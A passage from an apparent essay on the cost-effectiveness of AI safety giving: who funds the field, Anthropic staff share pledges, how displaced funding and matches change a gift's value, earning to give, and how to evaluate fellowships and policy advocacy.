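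The life-years estimate follows the same pattern. The cost per life-year is 4,000 times lower in the best guess than in the low version. A factor of 250 comes from differences in how much risk the field removes, and a factor of 16 from differences in how much work that takes. Better salary data would therefore barely narrow the range, and a full census of the field would still leave most of it.

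## What a donation adds, and earning to give

A donor can use a project's price per basis point to work out what her gift buys, but only if other funders still give what they would have given without it. Funders often check what a project has already raised before they decide. In AI safety, much depends on how Coefficient Giving reacts, because it supplies more than half of the philanthropic money.

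### Who pays for AI safety

In Manifund's forecast of roughly $1.85 billion for 2026, the OpenAI Foundation accounts for another 14%, Longview Philanthropy for 11% and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 3%. Some organisations depend on Coefficient Giving even more than the field as a whole does. Benjamin Todd wrote in early 2025 that many got around 80% of their budget from it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant.

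This forecast leaves out spending by governments and AI companies, but headcount gives a rough idea of how much they spend. Of the 600 technical staff in the September 2025 tally, 105, or a little over a sixth, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic or OpenAI. Their share of spending is probably larger, since company researchers earn more and use more compute. Companies also support some outside research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, but a group can't use these to pay salaries.

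The OpenAI Foundation could give far more than it does. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in late 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The $250 million it was expected to spend on AI safety in 2026 is 0.2% of that.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, and the shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes several streams of giving that depend on the share price. The table values these streams using the 23 November share price of $87.64.

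| Source | Value | When charities could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff pledges | $49 billion | As staff donate |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Mostly from mid to late 2027, and not legally binding |

By December 2026, AI safety groups had probably received very little of this. Anthropic had announced $200 million for research on AI and jobs and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It had also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this was company spending on policy. Some donors have cash. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*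 (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion. Other staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

It is much less clear how much will go to AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises TechCrunch interviews suggesting that staff will favour safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. But about half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the donation programme, and Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) counts only about 50 current and former employees who have publicly promised a tenth of their income. Most of the donors may therefore have no ties to effective altruism. The earliest employees have the closest ties and probably the most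 shares, so the number of donors with ties is a poor guide to how much of the money they will give.

If a tenth of the staff pledges and matches goes to AI safety over ten years, that is $700 million a year, which would add 38% to the 2026 funding forecast. If a quarter goes there over three years, that is $5.8 billion a year, which would roughly quadruple the field's funding. Nothing yet rules out either scenario. Donors can put shares into *donor-advised funds*, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

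Funders are already acting on the expectation of more money. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work later. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot but didn't expect to dominate. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports both and quotes the head of another philanthropic organisation on how hard it is to spend such sums well. The few dozen AI safety grantmakers in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* would struggle to handle four times the money.

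The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an answer of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who provide much of the field's existing money, are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit most of the large funders at once. Donations from someone whose savings are in something else would then be unusually valuable. But a crash might mean that AI was advancing more slowly, which would make safety work less urgent.

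If large donations arrive later, they will also reduce the value of a gift made today, because both add to the total work done before dangerous systems arrive. Today's gift keeps more of its value if it buys something that money can't buy quickly in 2027, such as a year's experience for a future mentor. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared for the same donors by building up a supply chain for the phones its recipients need.

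### Displaced funding

When another donor withholds money from a project because it has already been funded (*displaced funding*), that money usually goes to something else, so the first gift still does some good:

> value of a gift = (1 − d) × value of the project + d × value of the other funder's next-best project

Here *d* is the chance that the other funder withdraws the same sum. If *d* is 50% and the next-best project is 60% as good, the gift is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80% of its face value. A $100,000 gift would then do as much good as an $80,000 gift that displaced no other funding.

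When *d* is 100%, the donor is in effect paying for the other funder's next-best project, whichever project she chooses. This can change which of two projects is the better one to give to. Suppose one project is twice as good as the weakest project Coefficient Giving would fund, and assume a 90% chance that Coefficient Giving would otherwise pay for it. A gift to it is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 times as much as funding that weakest project. A gift to a project that is only 1.3 times as good as the weakest one, but that Coefficient Giving will never fund, is worth the full 1.3 and so does more.

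A donor can often learn something about *d* by asking how the large funder sets its grant. If the funder tops up an organisation to an agreed budget, almost every outside dollar displaces one of the funder's. If it pays a fixed sum, outside donations displace none of its money, at least this year. If it refuses to provide more than half of the budget, an outside gift may even lead it to give more.

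The value of the next-best project is harder to judge, since a funder with too few grantmakers may leave the freed money in the bank for another year. If that delay reduces the value by a fifth, the 60% in the first example becomes 48%, and the gift is worth 74% of its face value instead of 80%.

GiveWell makes the same kind of adjustment, which it calls *leverage and funging*. For malaria nets, the other funders are mainly governments and the Global Fund, an international health fund. GiveWell estimates how likely they are to pay if it doesn't, and how much good their money would otherwise do. If there is a 30% chance that a government would have paid, and its other spending is a third as effective, the gift is again worth 80% of its full value (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3). Leverage is the opposite case, in which a gift leads others to spend more. If a gift has a 30% chance of attracting an equal sum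 that would otherwise have done 60% as much good, its value rises by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

GiveWell can more easily judge what other funders would do, because many countries buy bed nets every few years and it can check whether other funders filled the gaps it left. An AI safety donor mainly has to predict what one dominant funder would do. That funder's budget roughly tripled in a year, so its past behaviour is weak evidence of what it would fund now.

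### Waiting for someone else to pay

Two donors who know about displacement may each hold back and hope that the other pays, which GiveWell called the "giver's dilemma" in 2014. Suppose two donors each value a project at 100, and either could fund it alone. Each also has a favourite alternative, which she values at 80 and the other donor values at 20. If the first donor funds the project, the second funds her own favourite, and the first values the outcome at 120 (100 + 20). If the second funds the project instead, the first values the outcome at 180 (100 + 80). If both fund their favourites, each values the outcome at 100 (80 + 20).

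Waiting is therefore better for her whenever she thinks the other donor is more than 25% likely to pay. If both think so, both wait, and the project they each rank first gets nothing. The problem arises because they disagree about the alternatives. If each valued the other's favourite alternative as highly as her own, she wouldn't care which of them paid. GiveWell's preferred solution was for donors to agree on a split in advance, which requires a large funder to announce its share and keep to it even when a funding gap remains.

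A charity may announce that a wealthy supporter will match every gift, when he would have given the whole sum anyway. In that case, the match adds nothing to the value of other donors' gifts. If there is a 20% chance that he would hold back unmatched money, and his next-best use for it is 60% as good, a one-for-one match adds 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, to the value of a gift instead of the advertised 100%.

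Anthropic's match for its staff looks more genuine. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge, and it has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. The company would presumably have kept those shares without the pledges. A longer-serving employee's $100,000 becomes $400,000. If her charity also has the 50% displacement described above, the gift is worth $320,000.

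### Where a small donor can add more

Displacement is close to zero for projects that the largest funder won't support. Todd's early 2025 list of such projects included many right-leaning US think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, organisations from the rationalist community, and think tanks abroad that didn't want to appear influenced by an American funder. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal AI safety grant. That estimate predates Coefficient Giving's rapid growth in 2026. It also isn't neutral, because a funder that wants others to share the cost has a reason to praise the opportunities it recommends to them, though it gains nothing directly from projects it can't fund.

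Some funding gaps abroad now have dedicated funders. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, so a donor with $20,000 could still fund a project too small for this call.

Political advocacy is another funding gap. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, can't pay for election campaigns, and US law restricts its support for lobbying. Anthropic's new fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving either, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. An individual can fund both, though without a tax deduction. But Anthropic's $40 million gift shows that some campaign groups have rich backers, and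 giving such a group $10,000 adds little. A group that wants stricter rules than Anthropic does is less likely to find such a backer.

Very early grants can be valuable because they attract other money. Suppose $20,000 raises a founder's chance of winning $1 million from a large funder by 10 percentage points, and the funder's next-best project is 60% as good. The gift adds 0.1 × 0.4 × $1 million, or $40,000, on top of the value of whatever she does with the $20,000. This holds only if she couldn't have gone straight to the large funder. Founders are more likely to be able to do that now, because Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites them to start ambitious safety projects.

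A broader group of donors may also protect an organisation's independence. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express that non-profits tend to move their programmes towards available funding. Some people in AI safety worry that donors with Anthropic shares will favour technical research over work that opposes AI companies. The research group FAR.AI lists five main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and says that its varied funding helps it stay independent. It doesn't say how much of the funding each supporter provides, so most of it could still come from one of them.

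A small donor acting alone can do little to reduce an organisation's reliance on one large funder. If an organisation has a budget of $10 million and gets 80% of it from one funder, other donors would have to add $3.3 million to bring that share down to 60%.

### Leaving the choice to professionals

However, a small donor may be worse at choosing than professional grantmakers, who see hundreds of applications, can ask for confidential references and know which projects failed before. If a donor spends 20 hours deciding where to give $5,000, that time might be worth as much as the gift.

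If projects vary in value as much as researchers do when σ is 1.5, and each judge funds the tenth they rate highest, the earlier table implies that a professional with a correlation of 0.5 picks projects three times as good as the average, and an amateur with a correlation of 0.2 picks projects 1.6 times as good. Even if money given through the professional loses a fifth of its value to displacement, it does 2.4 times as much good as money given to an average project, which is 50% more than the amateur's gift. The amateur does better only if she knows something the professional doesn't, for instance because she has worked with the applicant.

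A donor also risks funding a project that others rejected for good reasons. If ten funders have each turned down a project because they thought it might do harm, the eleventh should ask for their reasons before funding it rather than guess, since some of the ten may only have copied the others.

Deference has become less straightforward since the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Longview's public fund chooses projects that it can easily explain to a wide range of donors, so it will tend to miss unusual ones. Another option is a *donor lottery*. For example, ten people each put in $10,000, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all $100,000 goes. Each person still directs $10,000 in expectation, but only the winner has to do the research, and $100,000 justifies far more research than $10,000.

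### Earning to give compared with direct work

*Earning to give* means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. To compare it with working in AI safety, one can ask an employer how much money it would give up, beyond the salary it would save, rather than lose a hire for a year. Then:

> donation needed = sum the employer would forgo / share of a donation's value that survives displacement

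If the employer would forgo $300,000, and a donation adds 70% of its value, the donor has to give about $430,000 a year to do as much good.

The employer's answer should already allow for the next candidate, so discounting it again for replaceability would be a mistake. But it leaves out what displaced candidates do elsewhere. In the earlier chain of applicants, a hire added 44% of her output to her own employer's work and 61% to the field's. At that ratio, a hire worth $300,000 to the employer is worth $416,000 to the field, and the donation needed rises to about $590,000. A donor who chooses projects well could need to give much less. If she finds a project where a dollar does twice as much as it would for that employer, the original $430,000 falls to $215,000.

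Employers find it hard to say how large a donation would make up for losing a hire, and their answer depends on how much money they already have. An organisation that has plenty of money but can't find a head of operations might want an enormous sum to give one up. One that is about to run out of cash might accept far less for the same person.

Few salaries allow anyone to donate $430,000 a year. An Anthropic employee with a three-for-one match could do it by pledging about $108,000 of shares. But working for an AI company may increase the risk if the job makes models more capable, and the donation would have to outweigh that. Many of Anthropic's richest donors joined a small company because it was worried about AI safety, not because they planned to earn to give, and its shares became extremely valuable. Someone who joins in 2027, when the company is already worth more than $1 trillion,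 can't expect nearly as much growth.

### How the advice has changed

When money is plentiful, employers would give up more of it to keep a good hire, and other funders are more likely to have paid for whatever a donor supports. Both changes raise the donation needed to match the hire. If the employer would give up $600,000 instead of $300,000, and 50% of the donation is additional instead of 70%, the donation needed is $1.2 million. When money is scarce, the figures might be $150,000 and 90%, which gives $167,000. Advice that is right under one of these funding conditions could therefore be badly wrong under the other.

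80,000 Hours promoted earning to give in its first years, when effective altruism had few large donors. In 2015 it said that only a small proportion of its readers should earn to give in the long run. Todd's 2021 estimates suggested that the funding committed to the movement had since grown faster than the number of people in it, which strengthened the case for direct work.

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a Future Fund that planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of earning to give. FTX collapsed in November, and he later went to prison for fraud. Coefficient Giving paused most of its new funding commitments for work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its standards. Some people who had left well-paid jobs to start safety projects now had to compete for much less money. 80,000 Hours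 became somewhat more favourable to earning to give again.

The people who made that move in 2022 relied on one fortune that existed mostly on paper. Anthropic's shares are easier to value and are backed by a real business, but its founders can withdraw their pledges, so giving up a career in 2027 because of those pledges would be riskier than doing so with a signed grant for two years' salary.

80,000 Hours again puts direct work first. Its post of 30 November 2026, *It's still up to us in 2027*, urges readers to spend the coming year working on AI safety. That is sound advice for anyone an employer would struggle to replace, because a lot of money is on the way and few people can use it well. People with high incomes and no offer of a job where they would be hard to replace can still do a lot by giving, especially to projects that large funders avoid, and before the spring of 2027, when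 most Anthropic staff will be able to donate the bulk of their shares.

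## Measuring training programmes and field-building

A donor who can't find enough researchers to fund can pay to train more. Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by one of its grantmakers. What such a grant adds depends on a chain of steps:

> researcher-years added = places × share who finish × (share who enter the field − share who would have entered anyway) × years they stay

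Suppose a training programme admits 100 people, 95 finish, and 80% of those who finish work in AI safety for five years. Together they do 380 years of work. But if 60% of the 95 would have gone into AI safety anyway, the programme added only 95 of those years. It may also have helped those 57 people start sooner, and six months each would add another 28.5 years. An evaluator then has to weight the added years by the quality of the work.

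Selecting participants for commitment raises a programme's entry rate but lowers its impact. If a programme admits only people who are already set on AI safety, nearly all of them will enter the field, but nearly all would have done so anyway. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that less committed participants are more likely to drift away, but that a programme has more room to change what they do.

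### Quality-adjusted research years

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the whole chain comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which modelled several programmes in 2023. Its unit is the *quality-adjusted research year*, or QARY. As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines it, one QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the peak of a career, on adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with doctored inputs). Weights convert any other year of research into this unit:

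| Adjustment | Weight |
|---|---|
| Role | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Multiple of the average machine-learning researcher |
| Relevance of topic | Adversarial robustness 1, trojans (hidden triggers in a model) 10, topics CAIS thinks barely relevant 0 |
| Productivity | Fraction of the person's own peak |
| Timing | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying | Chance that the person is still in AI research |

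The model multiplies the weights together for each year of a participant's career and adds up the results over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

One of the programmes paid undergraduates stipends for safety research. It cost $50,000, enough for about 24 students by the published figures. In a crude first estimate, each student has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist who works on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60, and would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant. Each student then adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs, for a total of 28. More detailed career odds, including some chance of a professorship, raise the total to 130, and adjusting for ability and choice of topic raises it to 900. Adjusting for productivity, dropping out and delay then cuts it to 17, or 340 QARYs per $1 million. The cut is mostly because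 research done eight years from now, when a student might be finishing a PhD, counts for only a sixth as much as research today.

The other results vary enormously. NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference. The last two rows are benchmarks in which the money directly pays someone to do research.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for secondary school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
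| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social scores about 6,000 times as high as Atlas, almost entirely because it cost less per person. Atlas cost roughly $80,000 for each of about 110 students, while the social cost about $17 for each of 300 guests. The benefit per person is similar, at 0.4 QARYs for a student and 0.5 for a guest. A student might go on to do decades of useful research, but probably won't, and any such research is years away. The guests are already researchers, and some are professors, so even a slight change in what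 they work on has an immediate effect.

The social's score is most sensitive to that slight change. In the model, the event raises the average relevance of a guest's research from 0.206 to 0.257. A reader who found these values in the code was surprised that one social could make people's research 25% more relevant. CAIS had asked practitioners for their beliefs about such shifts and then adjusted the answers for consistency, a method it conceded was not robust. If the true shift is a hundredth as large, the social scores 290, a little below the stipends. In any case, nobody could spend $1 million this way, because it would take about 190 socials.

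Readers also asked how one scientist's year could be worth 84 QARYs. The benchmark assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as the average, works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and would otherwise have done nothing relevant. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the code and found every ability setting equal to one. With a scientist of average ability, the benchmark drops from 170 to 17. The student group, which falls slightly short of the published benchmark, would then beat it by a factor of eight. Putting QARYs straight into a response curve would also be a mistake, because the curve would count that scientist's work as one researcher-year rather than 84.

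CAIS called its inputs first-pass guesses, and the Atlas organisers were too busy to go through theirs with it. It calculated that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. The ranking of the student programmes is more stable, because most changes to the inputs raise or lower all of their estimates together.

The comparison between students and professionals depends on the 20% annual discount, which CAIS defends by arguing that early researchers help a subfield grow. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more useful each year as AI advances would value a year of work eight years from now 26 times as highly as CAIS does. A near deadline would instead favour professionals, who can contribute sooner. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028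 would already give less priority to the earliest stages of training. Another replied that newcomers with AI tools don't need five years of experience to be useful, and that most of the impact of people in AI safety doesn't come from their research. QARYs can't be used to test that last claim because they assign no value to lobbyists or officials.

### What alumni say

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 now work on AI safety. In 2024, it surveyed its first four cohorts and heard from 72 people, or 46%. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. Depending on what the people who didn't answer were doing, the share across all four cohorts could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. Only 1.4% of respondents said they worked on making AI more capable, compared with about 10% in later data on MATS alumni. The later data cover more cohorts, but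 people who have left safety work may well be less inclined to answer a survey.

The survey also asked whether respondents' publications would have happened without MATS, and 78% said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. The combined figure doesn't show how many gave each answer, which matters for estimating MATS's effect. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, MATS could have caused anything from 16% to 55% of the publications. About a quarter of respondents said that MATS had brought publication forward by at least a month. There was no comparison group, so all these figures depend on alumni's guesses about what would have happened without MATS.

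In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS alumni could say how the programme had helped them. Research or technical skill got 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The last three matter for the counterfactual because they help alumni partly at the expense of other applicants, and the field gains only if employers choose better as a result. According to the analysis of this survey, the results should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply. MATS may also have miscoded some answers, since its table lists 94% of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same cohort at leading AI companies.

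BlueDot's estimate for its 2022 alignment course is more useful because it subtracts the people who would have entered the field anyway. Of 342 participants, 18 already worked on AI safety at the start, and 123 did so by early 2024. BlueDot compared people's original career plans with their later survey answers and judged that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been in the field without the course. That is about a fifth of the apparent effect, compared with the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's courses, though BlueDot was judging its own work.

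Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% worked in AI safety. Clay worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and decided case by case what counted as safety work. He could include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field have less reason to mention it. More than a fifth of those he included had done another fellowship, so the separate figures for each programme count some people twice.

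In 2023, Coefficient Giving instead surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked for the four main influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving funded. University groups came up in 25% of answers, MATS in 2% and Atlas in 2%. This is decent evidence that student groups shape careers, but the survey left out people who joined a group and then went into unrelated work. It also doesn't show that groups influence careers more per member than MATS, which had run only a few cohorts by then.

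Outside evaluations are rare. AI Safety Camp commissioned one from the consultancy Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin disclose in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that Arb's directors had been through the camp themselves. In 2026 an evaluator new to AI safety audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. The audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, concludes that nobody has run the study needed to answer that question, and argues that cheap designs using existing records could answer it without slowing anyone down.

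### Better comparisons

NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants just above a programme's admission cutoff with those just below it. If a programme has 120 places, the applicants ranked 120th and 121st are probably about equally good, but only one gets in. If 75% of those just above the cutoff later work in AI safety and 60% of those just below it do, the programme has raised entry into the field by about 15 percentage points for applicants near the cutoff. The effect may be larger or smaller for the strongest applicants.

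Economists have used this design on much larger groups. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) compares barely admitted and barely rejected applicants at all 35 public universities in Texas. The typical barely admitted student was 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more. In *Breaking Ties*, Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Narita studied New York, where lotteries and cut-offs decide many school places. They found that highly graded schools do improve results, but by less than a simple comparison of pupils suggests. For selective schools, they called the exaggeration "egregious". Alumni figures from a fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants are likely to exaggerate its effect in the same way.

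MATS already has the records for a study like this. MATS (2026) describes about 2,200 applications for its summer cohort. Roughly the top 600 by score reached the last stage, where mentors made about 120 offers and put 63 people on waiting lists. The line between an offer and the waiting list is a better cut-off to study than the one at 600, because applicants just above 600 almost never got a place. With about 60 people on each side of that line per cohort, two cohorts would probably be enough to detect a rise in employment from 60% to 80%. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about five.

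MATS has made one comparison around a score threshold. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines whether mentors chose applicants who scored below the threshold but reached the last stage by other routes. This gives some evidence about the scoring, but doesn't measure the fellowship's effect on a career.

Some rejected applicants reapply or join other fellowships. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the summer applicants had applied before. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists Astra, the Anthropic Fellows programme and several others at the same level as MATS. Suppose 90% of people with an offer and 30% of those narrowly rejected end up in some fellowship, and the first group's later employment rate is 12 percentage points higher. Dividing 12 by the 0.6 difference in attendance, a fellowship then raises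 employment by about 20 points for people whose attendance depended on the offer. Somebody deciding whether to fund MATS should use the 12-point figure, because the other fellowships would still exist without it. The 20-point figure is closer to what a funder of fellowships in general needs.

Random admission would be more convincing still, and it might barely lower the quality of a cohort. In three MATS cohorts, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test that predicted who got in didn't predict the ratings. Both results cover only people MATS admitted, and those with low test scores presumably had other strengths, so the test could still be useful for ruling people out. But the results suggest that choices near the bar are partly luck. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by a fellow who had been rejected by eight of nine mentors'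 streams and by two other fellowships. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* found that its top-rated applicants were hardly more likely than others to produce a good project (14% against 12%), though facilitators recommended them twice as often. A programme that drew lots among its last 40 candidates for 20 places would lose very little quality and gain a proper comparison group. No AI safety programme seems to have published a result from such a lottery.

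Employers who have hired a programme's alumni could provide information that neither design measures. They can say whether they would have interviewed the person without the fellowship, and who their second choice was. If the second choice was nearly as good and now does safety research elsewhere, the fellowship has changed little besides who got the job. Employers also have less reason than alumni to overstate the programme's effect out of gratitude.

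### What another fellowship adds

All of these designs measure the effect of a training place when the rest of the field stays the same, but the field will change in 2026. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected that year went into AI safety, the field would gain at least 1,600 people. It has perhaps 3,000 now, and at its earlier growth rate of 21% it would add only about 630 jobs.

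With 1,600 candidates for 630 jobs, a new programme that trains 50 more people can expect about 19 of them to be hired. Its alumni survey will show a 38% success rate, but the field will still have 630 new workers. The programme has added only the difference between the work of those 19 and the work of the people who would otherwise have had the jobs. The large sums expected from Anthropic's staff could create more jobs, but new junior jobs also need mentors.

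So far, the quality of fellows doesn't seem to have fallen. Mentors' average ratings at MATS stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, though mentors may be grading fellows relative to others in the same cohort. Pivotal, another research fellowship, pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant, so it evidently thinks there are better candidates it hasn't reached.

A new programme can add more where few others train people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommends targeting senior people or jobs that employers still can't fill. For instance, very few programmes teach AI security, although nearly half of the AI company vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information security skills. An experienced security engineer could also start within a year. Under CAIS's discount for delay, their work would keep 80% of its value, while the work of an undergraduate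 eight years away from a PhD would lose most of its value.

Donors should also check whether a company would pay for the same training. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a safety fellowship to run from September to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). If a donor's programme competes for the same applicants, some of its fellows would otherwise have trained at OpenAI's expense. The donor might still prefer to pay, so that fellows learn the work somewhere more independent.

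Each new programme also takes up the time of people it rejects. If the 2,200 MATS applicants spent ten hours each on their applications, they used 11 years of working time in total. The 120 people with offers will spend a combined 30 years or so in the fellowship, if it lasts three months. To save applicants' time, Pivotal has shortened its main application form to under an hour.

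## Estimating the effect of policy work and advocacy

Donors can also pay people to campaign for laws on AI. For a single law, the impact equation becomes:

> impact = change in the chance that the law passes × chance that it survives and is enforced × risk it removes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group spends $2 million campaigning for a bill that would make AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities. The campaign raises the bill's chance of passing from 40% to 45%. If it passes, there is a 50% chance that the law will still exist and be enforced when a dangerous system arrives. In that case, the law lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10 basis points. The campaign's impact is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 basis points, at a cost of $8 million per basis point.

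That answer assumes that a defeated bill never comes back. The table gives the results if a defeat would only have delayed or weakened the law. It assumes a 20% chance that the system arrives during a one-year delay, and that a weaker law would remove 6 basis points instead of 10.

| If the bill fails | Campaign's impact (basis points) | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| No law ever passes | 0.25 | $8 million |
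| The same law passes a year later | 0.05 | $40 million |
| A weaker law passes at once | 0.10 | $20 million |
| A weaker law passes a year later | 0.13 | $15 million |

The price varies fivefold, although the campaign and the bill are the same in every row.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Credit for a law is harder to assign than credit for a research paper, which lists the people who wrote it. A law passes because of legislators, their staff, companies, campaigners and voters, and several of them can plausibly claim that it would have failed without them. Shapley values could split the credit, but they wouldn't show what one more campaign would change. There are also very few laws to compare, and opponents react to campaigns. If a campaign leads the other side to spend more, an evaluator sees two large campaigns and a close vote, and can't tell how the vote would have gone without either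 campaign.

Advocacy may also succeed by preventing something from happening. In May 2025, PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt to the most advanced AI development, asked its supporters to write to Congress against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. The vote would look the same whether the ban never had a chance and the letters were wasted, or letters like these helped make it so unpopular.

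An election can quickly make an estimate of policy work's impact obsolete. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Michaël Trazzi (2025) asked whether there were any public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities, and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy replied that such estimates go out of date quickly. For example, a group working with one political party might lose much of its expected value after an election. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that Democrats won back Congress in November 2026 and are stressing the need to regulate AI. If a federal law passes in 2027, the groups that lobbied for it will claim credit, but the election may have contributed more than their lobbying.

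### Methods of attribution

In *process tracing*, an evaluator follows one decision step by step and considers what evidence each explanation would have left behind. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a group's lobbying caused an amendment, and then finds the group's wording in the final text. She would expect to find it 80% of the time if the group caused the amendment, and 20% of the time if it didn't, since the group and the legislators might both have copied another state's law. Her estimate should rise to 63%.

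*Contribution analysis* starts from the group's account of how its work leads to a law, for example that briefings win over a sponsor, who then wins over a committee. The evaluator collects evidence for each step and for rival explanations. This can show that the group probably helped, but not how much it changed the bill's chance of passing, which is needed for the calculation.

Interviews with legislators' staff have a similar problem. *Talking to Congress*, which draws on ten conversations with current and former congressional staff, found general agreement that messages from voters can help in some circumstances, but little direct measurement of their effect. In a survey described in *Writing Your Representatives*, an analysis of letter-writing and phone campaigns, senior congressional staff rated personal messages from voters above lobbyists. Lobbyists told the analyst the opposite.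 Both answers may be biased, since staff have a reason to flatter voters and lobbyists have a reason to promote lobbying.

Advocacy groups can count their own results, but these counts need to be interpreted as carefully as alumni surveys. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed backed a statement acknowledging that AI poses an extinction risk. This suggests that the briefings had some effect, because ControlAI had been told that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. But ControlAI initially looked for lawmakers interested in AI, some of whom might have signed anyway, and signing a statement is much easier than voting for a law.

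Comparisons between states use more data. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a study which found that US states with more climate protests between 1990 and 2007 had lower carbon dioxide emissions, even after the researchers adjusted for residents' ideology. The number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference. The fund pays for protests, so it has an interest in this result. Adjusting for ideology can't rule out that people who cared more about the climate both protested more and polluted less, and the number of organisations is a poor measure of how well they lobby.

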